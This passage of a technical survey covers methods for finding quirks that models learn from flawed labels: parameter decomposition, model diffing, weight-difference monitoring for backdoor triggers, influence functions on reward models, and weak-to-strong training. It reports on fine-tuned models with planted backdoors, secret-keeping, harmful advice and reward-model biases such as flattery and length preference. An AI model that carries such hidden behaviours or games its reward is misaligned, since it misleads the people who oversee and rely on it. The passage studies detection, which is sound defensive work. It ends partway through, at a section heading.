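Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights on The Pile, a large collection of text, and decomposed its 24 internal matrices. They allowed up to 38,912 parts, but the decomposition used only about 10,000. An average token needed 205 of those, or about 2%. Allowing more parts hardly changed the number used, which suggests that VPD doesn't create narrow parts just because more are allowed.

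The table shows how well the parts reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model needed to reach the same loss as the parts.

| Parts in use | Loss on held-out text | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the leftover matrix | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
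| Only parts with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

All the parts together perform almost as well as the original model, but the parts VPD marks as important perform only as well as the model did about an eighth of the way through training. What they miss could easily include rare behaviour.

The gap is larger when an adversary searches for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant parts. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the difference between the outputs as a KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25.3 after 160. They don't think a decomposition needs to withstand every possible adversary, since an adversary can exploit faint interference between unused parts, but they say theirs should be more robust than this.

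### "The princess lost her crown"

The model predicts "her" with probability 0.586 after the words "The princess lost". To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts needed for this one prediction and used gradients to trace how those parts affect each other.

They found two main routes. On the first, parts in the first layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that she is female to the word "lost". Removing one part of that attention layer's output changed the top prediction to "his". On the second route, parts in the first and third layers respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. Not all the parts are specialized, since one on the first route responds to women's names and related words but also to various other contexts, perhaps scientific ones.

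Six parts along these routes were enough to predict "her" with a probability of 0.895, higher than in the original model. But when an adversary could vary the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 parts withstood the adversary better, though the probability still fell to 0.443. The six parts can therefore produce the answer, but they don't fully explain how the model reaches it. An auditor who found a similarly small set for a quirk could mistake it for a full explanation.

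The researchers repeated the analysis with "The prince lost his crown". Of the 150 parts in the first set, 95 reappeared in the same positions. When the researchers ran the princess sentence using only the six main parts from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". They suggest the model may default to male pronouns unless something contradicts this.

The researchers also edited one part by hand to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but they had chosen an unusually easy case, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

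It is unclear whether VPD works on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared it with their own method, which ties each part to a pattern in the activations and trains the parts to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from. A language model was given four texts that activated one part and a fifth that activated a different part, and had to pick the odd one out. With VPD's parts, it was right 20% of the time on Gemma-2-2B and 22% on Qwen-3-8B, where chance is 20%. With the new method's parts, it was right 62% and 57% of the time. Cao and colleagues decomposed only one matrix in each model, so they didn't test VPD on a complete large model. Bushnaq and colleagues had found the parts of their small model about as easy to interpret as those from established methods, once they ignored very low importances.

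### What a quirk would look like

In the best case, a quirk would have its own part. An auditor examining the parts might find one that is active only on medical questions and favours the longer answer. The auditor would still need trusted labels to recognize this preference as a mistake, but wouldn't need to suspect a problem with medical questions beforehand.

The training objective can also work against this. Suppose one matrix in the network that compares answers contains a part $uv^\top$. The pattern $v$ carries the difference in accuracy between the two answers, and $u$ raises the score of the first answer. The length rule affects the same score, so it could use the same output pattern $u$ with a different input pattern $m$, which carries the difference in length on medical pairs and is absent elsewhere. Together they make

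$$uv^\top + um^\top = u(v+m)^\top$$

which is a single part. If accuracy still affects the network's confidence on medical pairs, keeping the two pieces separate would cost an extra part on every medical pair and save nothing on other pairs. The importance and frequency terms both favour merging them. The auditor would then see a part that is active on every pair and usually helps to choose the better answer.

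If the network completely ignored accuracy on medical pairs, the two pieces would be used on different inputs, and the frequency term would favour putting them in separate parts. So a supervisor's wrong rule may be easier to identify in the weights when the supervisor follows it strictly than when they only lean towards it.

A quirk could also be a default, as the male pronoun seems to be. If a network chooses the longer answer unless it finds a reason not to, it might have no part that becomes active when it makes the mistake. The auditor would then have to notice that a part that should have prevented the mistake was inactive.

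No published study appears to have planted a supervisor's error in a network and then looked for it with parameter decomposition. The closest attempts had other aims. *Exploration Fine Tuning with Parameter Decomposition*, a hackathon project, fine-tuned the same 67-million-weight model through its VPD parts, and got better results after narrowing the training to one part that dealt only with German. In the personal blog post *SVD and VPD*, bigsnarfdude reports running VPD on a 13-billion-weight model to see what fine-tuning had added. Bushnaq and colleagues propose decomposing only the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, but they have not done so.

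That proposal would help with the merged part. If the network already contained $uv^\top$ before training on the supervisor's labels, subtracting the old weights from the new ones would leave $um^\top$, the length rule alone. If the network learned about accuracy from the same labels, the difference would contain both terms. The comparison therefore works best when a model already represents the concept and the supervisor's labels mainly add the quirk.

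### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is called model diffing, and even simple versions can be informative. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give risky or harmful advice, six had learned to keep a word secret during a game, and one had learned a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

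The researchers ran each model and its original version on the first few tokens of 10,000 random texts, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At a middle layer, they computed the average difference in activations for each token position $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j=\mathbb{E}\big[h_j^{\text{after}}-h_j^{\text{before}}\big]$$

They then converted these differences into related words. Adding the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations while it was writing made its text resemble the fine-tuning data. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the related words included "culinary", and the model inserted recipes into answers on unrelated subjects.

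To measure how useful the activation differences were, Minder and colleagues gave the results to GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% without the activation differences, even with 50 prompts. This was a lenient standard, since naming the right topic was often enough. On a scale from 1 to 5, its answers scored at least 4 in 30% of cases with the differences and 1% without them.

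Minder and colleagues argue that these traces are artificially strong. Every example in a narrow training set shares a subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject on every input. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference with the original model's, loss on the fine-tuning data rose. Loss on ordinary text fell in two of the three models they tested, as expected if the trace is a form of overfitting.

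Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the traces. One unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples made a large difference, and at a one-to-one ratio, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify even the topic. Some models also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

Training on a supervisor's labels looks more like chat training than like training on a set of documents about cakes. In the medical example, the length rule makes only 5% of the labels wrong. The method also averages over random text, so it mainly detects changes that are present whatever the subject. It would probably detect that the network had learned to compare answers, but miss a rule that applies only to medical questions.

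### Diluted and conditional behaviour

Later methods cope better with diluted training. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that the two versions give to every possible next token:

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{after}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{before}}(x)$$

Here $\ell^v(x)$ is the score for token $v$ after text $x$. The method records the tokens whose scores rise most at each position, then lists those that appear most often across many texts. It can detect tokens that have become more likely but are still too unlikely for the model to write. It found more relevant tokens than Minder and colleagues' method at every dilution tested, up to two unrelated texts for each fine-tuning example.

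Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a model that other researchers had trained to have 52 biases of a reward model. In one pass over general text, they found tokens related to about a third of the biases. This is the closest any of these comparisons has come to a supervisor's errors. But someone without a list of the biases would have to work out which tokens pointed to a bias and which only reflected the subject or format of the training data.

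*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) learns a shared set of directions for the activations of the model before and after training, giving extra weight to directions that change. It found directions that caused the new behaviour in all ten narrowly fine-tuned models tested. These models were of the same types as those Minder and colleagues used, so the same objection applies.

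*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods, one based on sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into separate features) and one on a language model. Both detected that one model gave harmful advice, but neither detected a subtler change in another model, which had learned to respond as if its user were a woman. The differences they did report between the two versions of that model, such as more repetitive text, were real but were side effects of the fine-tuning. An auditor looking for a quirk could receive a similar list of real but irrelevant changes.

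### Reading the change in the weights

The change in a model's weights during training doesn't depend on which texts an auditor chooses, unlike activations and output scores. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) apply singular value decomposition to the difference $W_{\text{after}}-W_{\text{before}}$ and find that the few directions that account for most of it match newly trained behaviours. They then monitor the finished model for inputs whose activations point unusually strongly along one of these directions.

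According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), this monitoring method flagged between 56% and 100% of inputs that set off a backdoor (a hidden behaviour with a specific trigger), with at most 1% false alarms. It can't flag a behaviour that never occurs in the inputs it monitors. In a post about the work, *Weight-Diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, Zhong and Raghunathan describe the method as much coarser than parameter decomposition and unable to separate behaviours that share directions.

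*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) converts the main directions straight into words, so it doesn't need suitable inputs. This might reveal a backdoor that nobody has triggered. A quirk such as "choose the longer answer" may be harder to see, because it is a comparison and has no characteristic vocabulary.

How well weight comparison works also depends on the form of the training data. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* reduced the weight change in each matrix to its single strongest direction and used the result to audit models with planted behaviours. The audits succeeded in 85% to 98% of cases when the models had learned from synthetic documents. When the models had learned from example conversations, the success rate was only 18% to 38%, about the same as without the method. A supervisor's labels are also examples of behaviour, so the lower figures are probably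 a better indication of how well the method would detect what a model learned from them.

Even when researchers find the right directions, removing them may not separate one behaviour from another. In the three models fine-tuned on harmful advice, Nadaf deleted the part of each weight change that lay along the directions associated with a general tendency to be harmful, hoping to leave the narrow skill intact. In two of the models, performance on the narrow task fell more than the general tendency did, and in the third the two changed by similar amounts.

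The original model may be the wrong baseline for finding a supervisor's errors, because fine-tuning also teaches the model the concept and the answer format, and the supervisor's one-off errors are mixed in with any quirk. An auditor with enough trusted labels could fine-tune a second copy of the original model on those labels and compare the two fine-tuned models. Both would have learned the concept and the format, so more of the remaining difference should come from the supervisor's errors. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* similarly uses clean fine-tuned copies of the same model as a reference. Two training runs also differ by chance, so the auditor would need several models trained on each set of labels to know which differences came from the labels.

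## Tracing a reward model's biases to its raters' labels

An auditor who has the training data can use influence functions to estimate which labels gave a model a particular preference, without retraining the model once for every label. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used them on a reward model to find labels that favoured an answer for its length or flattery. They needed a small set of labels chosen to oppose the bias they were looking for.

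### From a rater's habit to a reward

A reward model gives each answer a score $r$. For every pair that a rater has judged, training tries to lower the loss

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into the probability that the rater picks the chosen answer. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

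*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses this formula to show how a reward model learns a systematic shift in raters' judgements. If the shift raises the probability of choosing one answer from 0.50 to 0.53, the model fits it by widening the reward gap between the two answers from 0 to about 0.12. This hardly matters for one pair, but if the same shift recurs across a class of prompts, the model can attach the extra reward to whatever feature the raters favoured. A chatbot trained on the model's scores will then learn to produce that feature.

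### The influence formula

Let $L$ be the average training loss and $\theta^*$ the trained weights, where the gradient of $L$ is zero. Suppose an auditor gives training pair $i$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. The best weights move by some amount $\Delta$, to a point where the new total gradient is zero:

$$\nabla L(\theta^*+\Delta)+\varepsilon\nabla\ell_i=0$$

For a small move, $\nabla L(\theta^*+\Delta)$ is approximately $H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of loss curvatures for every pair of weights. Solving for the move gives $\Delta=-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$. If $f$ is the behaviour the auditor wants to explain, it changes by about $\nabla f^\top\Delta$. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence of the pair:

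$$\mathcal{I}_f(i)=-\,\nabla f^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

The training gradient $\nabla\ell_i$ is the direction in which the pair pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian turns that push into a change in the weights, which is large in directions where the loss is flat and small where it curves sharply, because there the other examples hold the weights in place. The test gradient $\nabla f$ gives the effect of that change on the behaviour.

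Min and colleagues set $f$ to the loss on a small validation set, so a positive influence means that giving the pair more weight would make the model worse on that set.

Suppose a reward model has a single weight, which multiplies the difference in length between two answers. On a validation set where the shorter answers are better, raising this weight increases the loss, so the gradient of the validation loss might be 0.5. A training pair whose label favours the longer answer has a gradient of the opposite sign, say −0.4. If the curvature is 2, the pair's influence is −0.5 × ½ × (−0.4), or 0.1. Removing the pair from a training set of 10,000 corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/10{,}000$, so the formula predicts that the validation loss will fall by 0.00001.

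The preference loss complicates the tracing because its gradient contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the rater's choice. A label that the model predicts with 95% confidence therefore gets a tenth of the weight of one it predicts with 50%. Once a model has absorbed a quirk, it predicts the quirk's labels well, so each of them has little influence.

### Making the calculation affordable

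Min and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, using low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. These matrices contained about 42 million numbers in total, but the Hessian would still have almost two quadrillion entries.

They avoided computing it with an existing approximation called DataInf. Instead of averaging the curvature over all examples and then inverting the result, DataInf inverts each example's contribution separately and averages the inverses:

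$$H^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(I-\frac{v_jv_j^\top}{\lambda+v_j^\top v_j}\right)$$

Here $v_j$ is the gradient of training pair $j$, $n$ is the number of pairs, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse finite. Computing the influence now requires only dot products between gradients. Reversing the order of averaging and inverting introduces an error, and the worst-case error grows with layer size.

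Each gradient still takes 160 megabytes. The researchers shuffled its entries, flipped the signs of about half of them at random, and summed them into 65,536 bins, which roughly preserves dot products and shrinks the gradient to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients of 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, but computing the influences afterwards took 92 seconds. An auditor who has stored the compressed gradients can therefore test for many suspected biases quickly.

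### Planted preferences for length and flattery

For each experiment, Min and colleagues took 15,000 answer pairs from Anthropic's public collection of human preferences about helpfulness and planted a bias by flipping some labels. For length, they picked a fifth of the pairs and labelled the longer answer as preferred in all of them, which changed 6.56% of the labels. For flattery, they had two language models rate how sycophantic each answer was, then flipped 4.17% of the labels in favour of the more sycophantic answer.

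They then ranked the training pairs by influence. The table compares this ranking with four other detectors, which score each pair by the model's confidence or by how far the model's activations for that pair are from its activations for the validation pairs.

| | Length | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Validation pairs | 2,629 in which the shorter answer won | 171 in which the less sycophantic answer won |
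| AUC of influence (0.5 is chance) | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| AUC of the best other scoring detector | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Unflipped labels flagged when catching 80% of the flips | 33.6% | 51.1% |

Influence clearly beat the other detectors, but an auditor using it would still have a lot of labels to check. In the length experiment, catching 80% of the 984 flips means also flagging about 4,700 unflipped labels, or about six for every flip caught. Some of those unflipped labels could be mistakes by the original raters.

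The researchers also showed the pairs to GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro and asked which answer was more helpful. At the same rate of false alarms, influence caught 5.3% more of the length flips than GPT-4o and 25.6% more than Gemini. For flattery, the margins were 14.8% and 11.9%. Giving Gemini up to 50 worked examples instead of three did not help. Both judges date from 2024, so current models might do better.

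The length results lack a simple baseline, a detector that flags every pair in which the longer answer won. It would catch all the planted flips, and its AUC would be about 0.7 if the training pairs resemble the full validation data, where the longer answer won 57% of the time. Influence scored higher than that, but much of its success may come from detecting which answer is longer. Flattery is harder to measure directly, so the lower score for flattery may be the more useful result.

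### Mistakes in the original labels

Min and colleagues also trained reward models on the original labels, without planted flips, and took the 100 pairs ranked most harmful by influence. Four people, including two of the study's authors, judged these pairs without seeing the original labels. In the length experiment, they disagreed with 47 of the labels, agreed with 38 and called 15 pairs a tie. In 100 pairs chosen at random, they disagreed with only 13. For flattery, they disagreed with 55 of the labels ranked most harmful and 33 of the random ones.

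The method therefore finds real labelling mistakes, particularly with the length validation set. The survey does not show why the original raters made them. A rater might have chosen a long, inaccurate answer because it was long, or because its error was hard to spot.

Correcting the suspect labels had mixed results. In the length experiment, the researchers flipped the 9.84% of labels with the most harmful influence and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 64.1% on validation pairs in which the shorter answer won, but fell from 44.9% to 38.1% on pairs in which the longer one won. Weighted by the number of pairs, overall accuracy went from about 47% to 49%. Neither model did better than guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the correction improved the model's judgement.

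The flattery experiment is more encouraging. After the researchers flipped 6.26% of the labels, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 71.9% on pairs in which the less sycophantic answer was preferred and fell from 74.0% to 68.0% on the others. Overall accuracy rose from about 64% to 70%.

### What the validation set decides

Influence scores rank labels by how much they worsen performance on the validation set, so the choice of that set largely determines what the auditor finds. When Min and colleagues replaced the length validation set with pairs in which the longer answer was preferred, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, which means the ranking had almost reversed and the flipped labels now looked especially helpful. With the full validation set, which mixed both kinds of pair, influence scores could still be used to detect the flips, though less well.

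The validation labels came from the same data collection as the training labels, but they worked because the researchers selected pairs that opposed a bias they already suspected. Training labels that followed the raters' habits would look harmless if measured against a random sample of the raters' labels.

The auditor doesn't need many trusted labels. About 50 validation pairs gave nearly the best result for length, and about 100 did for flattery. But the pairs have to resemble the training data. The AUC for length fell to 0.620 with 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, a different preference dataset whose prompts are more varied and whose answers come from a newer model.

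### Alice and Bob

Min and colleagues also tried to correct a supervisor's rule instead of individual labels. They simulated two raters, Alice, an expert who labeled 432 pairs, and Bob, a non-expert who labeled 8,218. Both used the same scores for an answer's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted them differently. Alice's weights were 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, in that order, so she marked answers down for verbosity, while Bob rewarded it. In one version, Bob's weights were 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3. Across five versions of Bob, his labels matched Alice's about 73% of the time.

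The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and computed each label's influence on the loss over Alice's pairs. They split Bob's labels at the median influence and trained a linear classifier on the four scores to separate the more harmful half from the less harmful half. The classifier's weights became Bob's new strategy. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, and the cosine similarity between their weights rose by 0.45. About 50 of Alice's labels were enough for the procedure to work, but it made Bob's labeling worse when it used distances between activations instead of influence.

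All of Bob's mistakes follow a rule, so finding that rule is close to the problem of finding a quirk. The simulation also suggests that influence can be useful even when the list of suspect labels is too noisy to correct one by one, because an auditor can train a classifier to pick out what those labels have in common. This is easy in the simulation because the classifier receives the same four scores that produced Bob's mistakes, and his rule is linear. An auditor of human raters would have to guess which features mattered.

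### One label among hundreds

Influence estimates the effect of changing one label's weight while all the others stay the same. As with the memorization score, a label therefore looks unimportant if hundreds of others train the model to do the same thing. The usual estimate for a group of labels is the sum of their individual influences, which can still be far smaller than the group's actual effect.

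Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, derived the size of the error for a simple case. If a linear classifier's training data contain $k$ identical copies of an example, the effect of removing all of them on a test prediction is approximately

$$\text{effect}\approx\frac{\text{sum of the influences}}{1-kh}$$

where $h$ is the share of the curvature in that example's direction that one copy supplies. Influence uses the Hessian of the full training set, but removing the copies also removes curvature. With less curvature to hold the weights in place, they move further than the sum predicts.

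In the earlier medical example, suppose the length rule is active on 1,000 pairs, 500 with wrong labels and 500 in which the longer answer was better. If these pairs were identical and supplied nearly all the curvature in their direction, removing the 500 mislabeled pairs would halve that curvature, and the true effect would be twice the sum. Removing all 1,000 would leave almost no curvature, and the true effect could be many times the sum. Real medical pairs are not identical, so the error should be smaller.

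Koh and colleagues then measured the error in linear classifiers on five datasets, removing groups of between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. The groups' summed influences were often much smaller than the effects measured by retraining, but they ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The underestimate did not hold for test loss when removing a group lowered the loss, as an auditor would expect removing a quirk's labels to do. An auditor may therefore do better to measure the change in a model's scores than in its loss.

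They also grouped the examples in MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, by the crowdworker who wrote them. The summed influences of each worker's examples had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the effects of retraining without those examples. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence, and workers who improved the model on some genres of text made it worse on others. If a preference dataset records who labelled each pair, an auditor could test raters this way without knowing their quirks. The test would miss a quirk that all the raters share, unless the auditor measured their influence on trusted labels.

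Several later methods try to correct the sum. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) divides each example's influence by $1-h$, where $h$ is the example's share of the curvature, to account for the curvature lost when it is removed. In linear classifiers for images, text and sound, this predicted the effects of removing examples much better than uncorrected influence did, including the effect of removing a single mislabelled photograph. The advantage was greatest when there were few training examples per weight. But the method corrects each example separately. If 500 near-copies each supply a five-hundredth of the curvature, each correction is tiny, even though removing all 500 would eliminate the curvature. The theoretical guarantee therefore assumes that different examples mostly affect different directions, which is not true of a quirk's examples.

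Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for every pair of examples in a group:

$$\hat{\mathcal I}(S)=\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^\top u_S+\frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\,u_S$$

$u_S$ is the sum over the group of $H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $H_f$ is the curvature of the tested behaviour. The second term is large when the examples affect the behaviour in similar ways. Including it raised the rank correlation with retraining by up to 0.67 on groups of similar examples, but the largest network in that test was a small image classifier.

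A sum can also hide influences that cancel. A rater who judges programming questions well and medical ones badly might have a total influence near zero. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) split a group into clusters with similar effects before estimating its influence. This would let an auditor see the influence of the programming and medical labels separately, and it also made the estimates more accurate in their experiments on small classifiers.

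### Retraining on subsets

Retraining avoids these approximations. Feldman and Zhang reused the networks from their memorization experiment, each trained on a random 70% of the images, to measure how much each training image affected accuracy on each test image. Most of the test images that were strongly influenced by any training image were strongly influenced by only one.

Random subsets are a poor way to find a quirk, however. A random 70% of the medical example's labels would contain about 350 of the 500 wrong ones, and nearly always between 320 and 380. The networks trained on these subsets would all learn the length rule, so comparing them would not show where it came from. The auditor would have to remove labels in groups that might share a quirk, such as all the labels from one rater or on one subject, and retrain without each group.

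The same problem affects the usual test of influence methods, the linear datamodelling score. As *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) explains, researchers train models on random subsets of the data and check whether summed influences rank the results correctly. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for example, uses 100 subsets, each with half the training text. A method could score well on this test and still badly underestimate the effect of removing a whole quirk.

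### Disputes over accuracy in large models

Influence functions come from 1970s statistics, and researchers began applying them to neural networks in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to use them on language models with at least 810 million weights. They approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC that Merullo and colleagues' method can also use. They studied only pretrained models, so their results could not explain why a fine-tuned assistant preferred one answer to another.

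They also checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response function rather than by retraining. This function describes how the model's parameters would move if a training example were given more or less weight, while a penalty kept the model's outputs and parameters close to their current values. When training stopped before reaching a minimum, the formula's result is closer to this function than to the effect of retraining. But an auditor usually wants to know what would have happened without the label, and a good match with this function doesn't show that.

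In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian, to fine-tuning that may not have converged, and to the definition of influence functions, since a change in weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) had already reported that estimates for groups of training examples were fairly accurate in small networks but poor in large ones.

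Part of the disagreement may come from noise in retraining, because the chance difference between two training runs can be larger than the effect of one example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found almost no correlation between predicted and actual effects in individual runs of a small network, but a clear signal in averages over many runs. Averaging takes a lot of compute, however. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to check the effects of removing just 50 text sequences.

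*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared data attribution methods on selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best at all three, simpler baselines were sometimes competitive, and the results depended on each task's setup.

*Under the Influence* is more relevant to quirks because it tests whether influence can find the examples that teach a rule. The researchers removed every sentence they could identify with a particular grammatical construction from the training data, retrained a GPT-2-type model, and kept the test sentences that only the original model got right. They then checked whether the removed sentences ranked among the most influential for those test sentences. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained the construction. For reflexives such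 as "himself", the figure was only 30%, while a keyword search found the sentences with reflexives perfectly. Many of the other top sentences were related, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". If this holds for reward models, many labels near the top of an auditor's list could support a quirk without being wrong.

For reflexives and some other constructions, the method worked only when the researchers took each training sentence's influence on the correct test sentence and subtracted its influence on an incorrect version. An auditor could do something similar with two answers that differ only in length.

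Newer methods mostly make influence faster to compute or change what it measures. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse Hessian with statistics from randomly sampled weights near the trained ones, and apply the method to networks with billions of weights. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, measure each example's effect on a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept, instead of its effect on the loss for particular test examples. An auditor could use a direction for flattery, which might pick out flattering answers better than a validation set whose pairs also differ in other ways. Kowal and colleagues' fastest approximations did at least as well as standard influence functions and ran over 20 times faster, but became less accurate when the data differed substantially,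 as Min and colleagues' detector did with HelpSteer2.

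## Strong language models trained on a weaker model's labels

A language model has often learned a lot about a task before it is trained on a supervisor's labels, so wrong labels can conflict with what it has already learned. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large language models on labels produced by much smaller ones. The larger models usually became more accurate than their supervisors, but they also copied some of the supervisors' mistakes. The OpenAI researchers meant this as a small-scale version of a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

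### Performance gap recovered

The researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset, then used it to label the other half. They trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, and trained a second copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do with a perfect supervisor. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

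Their main measure is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

Each term is an accuracy on correctly labelled test data, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it matched the ceiling. In a side experiment with photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image network with an accuracy of 56.6%. A classifier built on a stronger network reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. Its PGR was (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6), or about 0.42.

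Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often had a PGR above 50%. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the student and supervisor were closer in size. On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, PGR was usually about 10%, which is discouraging for an auditor because raters' mistakes matter most in reward models.

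### Evidence that students copy mistakes

On the reward-modelling task, each student saw each training example only once. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy, measured against correct labels, often rose and then began to fall well before training ended. Seeing examples repeatedly cannot explain this decline, so the student was probably learning something general about the supervisor's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 percentage points on this task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

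Burns and colleagues also measured how often students agreed with their supervisors on test questions. If a supervisor gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a student that had learned the concept perfectly would agree with it on exactly those 70. A student that gets 75 right and agrees with the supervisor on 85 must share 20 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so those students were repeating some of their supervisors' mistakes.

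Some shared mistakes may be on hard questions that both models would have got wrong anyway. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) separated these out by comparing each student with a copy trained on correct labels, using 12 pairs of open models and 15 of the same language tasks. On questions that the copy got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student was right 71.9% of the time. It was wrong the other 28.1% of the time, which is a better estimate of how many mistakes the supervisor's labels caused, though chance differences between training runs will account for some of them.

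Copying a supervisor can also help a student answer correctly. Where the supervisor was right and the copy of the strong model trained on correct labels was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Training a student to disagree with its supervisor more often would lose some of these correct answers.

Larger students agreed with their supervisor less often, especially on the questions it got wrong. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever its labels contain. They suggest that pretrained models cannot easily reproduce the errors of smaller ones, at least when fine-tuned on limited data. Stronger weight decay and dropout, which had suppressed random errors in modular addition, made no significant difference here.

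### The confidence loss

The researchers then changed the training objective so that a student could hold on to its own answer when it disagreed with the supervisor. The new objective is

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f,f_w)+\alpha\,\text{CE}(f,\hat f)$$

Here $f$ is the student's predicted probability, $f_w$ is the supervisor's, and $\hat f$ is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, which measures how far a prediction is from its target. The rounding threshold adjusts so that half of the predictions in each batch become 1, which keeps the student from predicting the same answer for every question.

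This trains the student on a blend of the two models' answers. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 20% chance of being true, but the student classifies it as true. If the student's answer has a weight $\alpha$ of 0.75, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.80, so training reinforces the student's answer. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so that the student can first learn the task from the supervisor.

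With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Agreement with the supervisor fell, mainly on the questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases agreement fell below the student's accuracy, so the student fitted the concept better than it fitted the labels it had trained on. When the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, the confidence loss helped little or did harm.

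EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of them, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is consistent with the original result, since Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit at roughly these model sizes.

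The confidence loss strengthens the student's predictions whether or not they are correct. If the student has already learned a quirk by the time $\alpha$ rises, the blended labels will reinforce it too.

### A clearer concept behind biased answers

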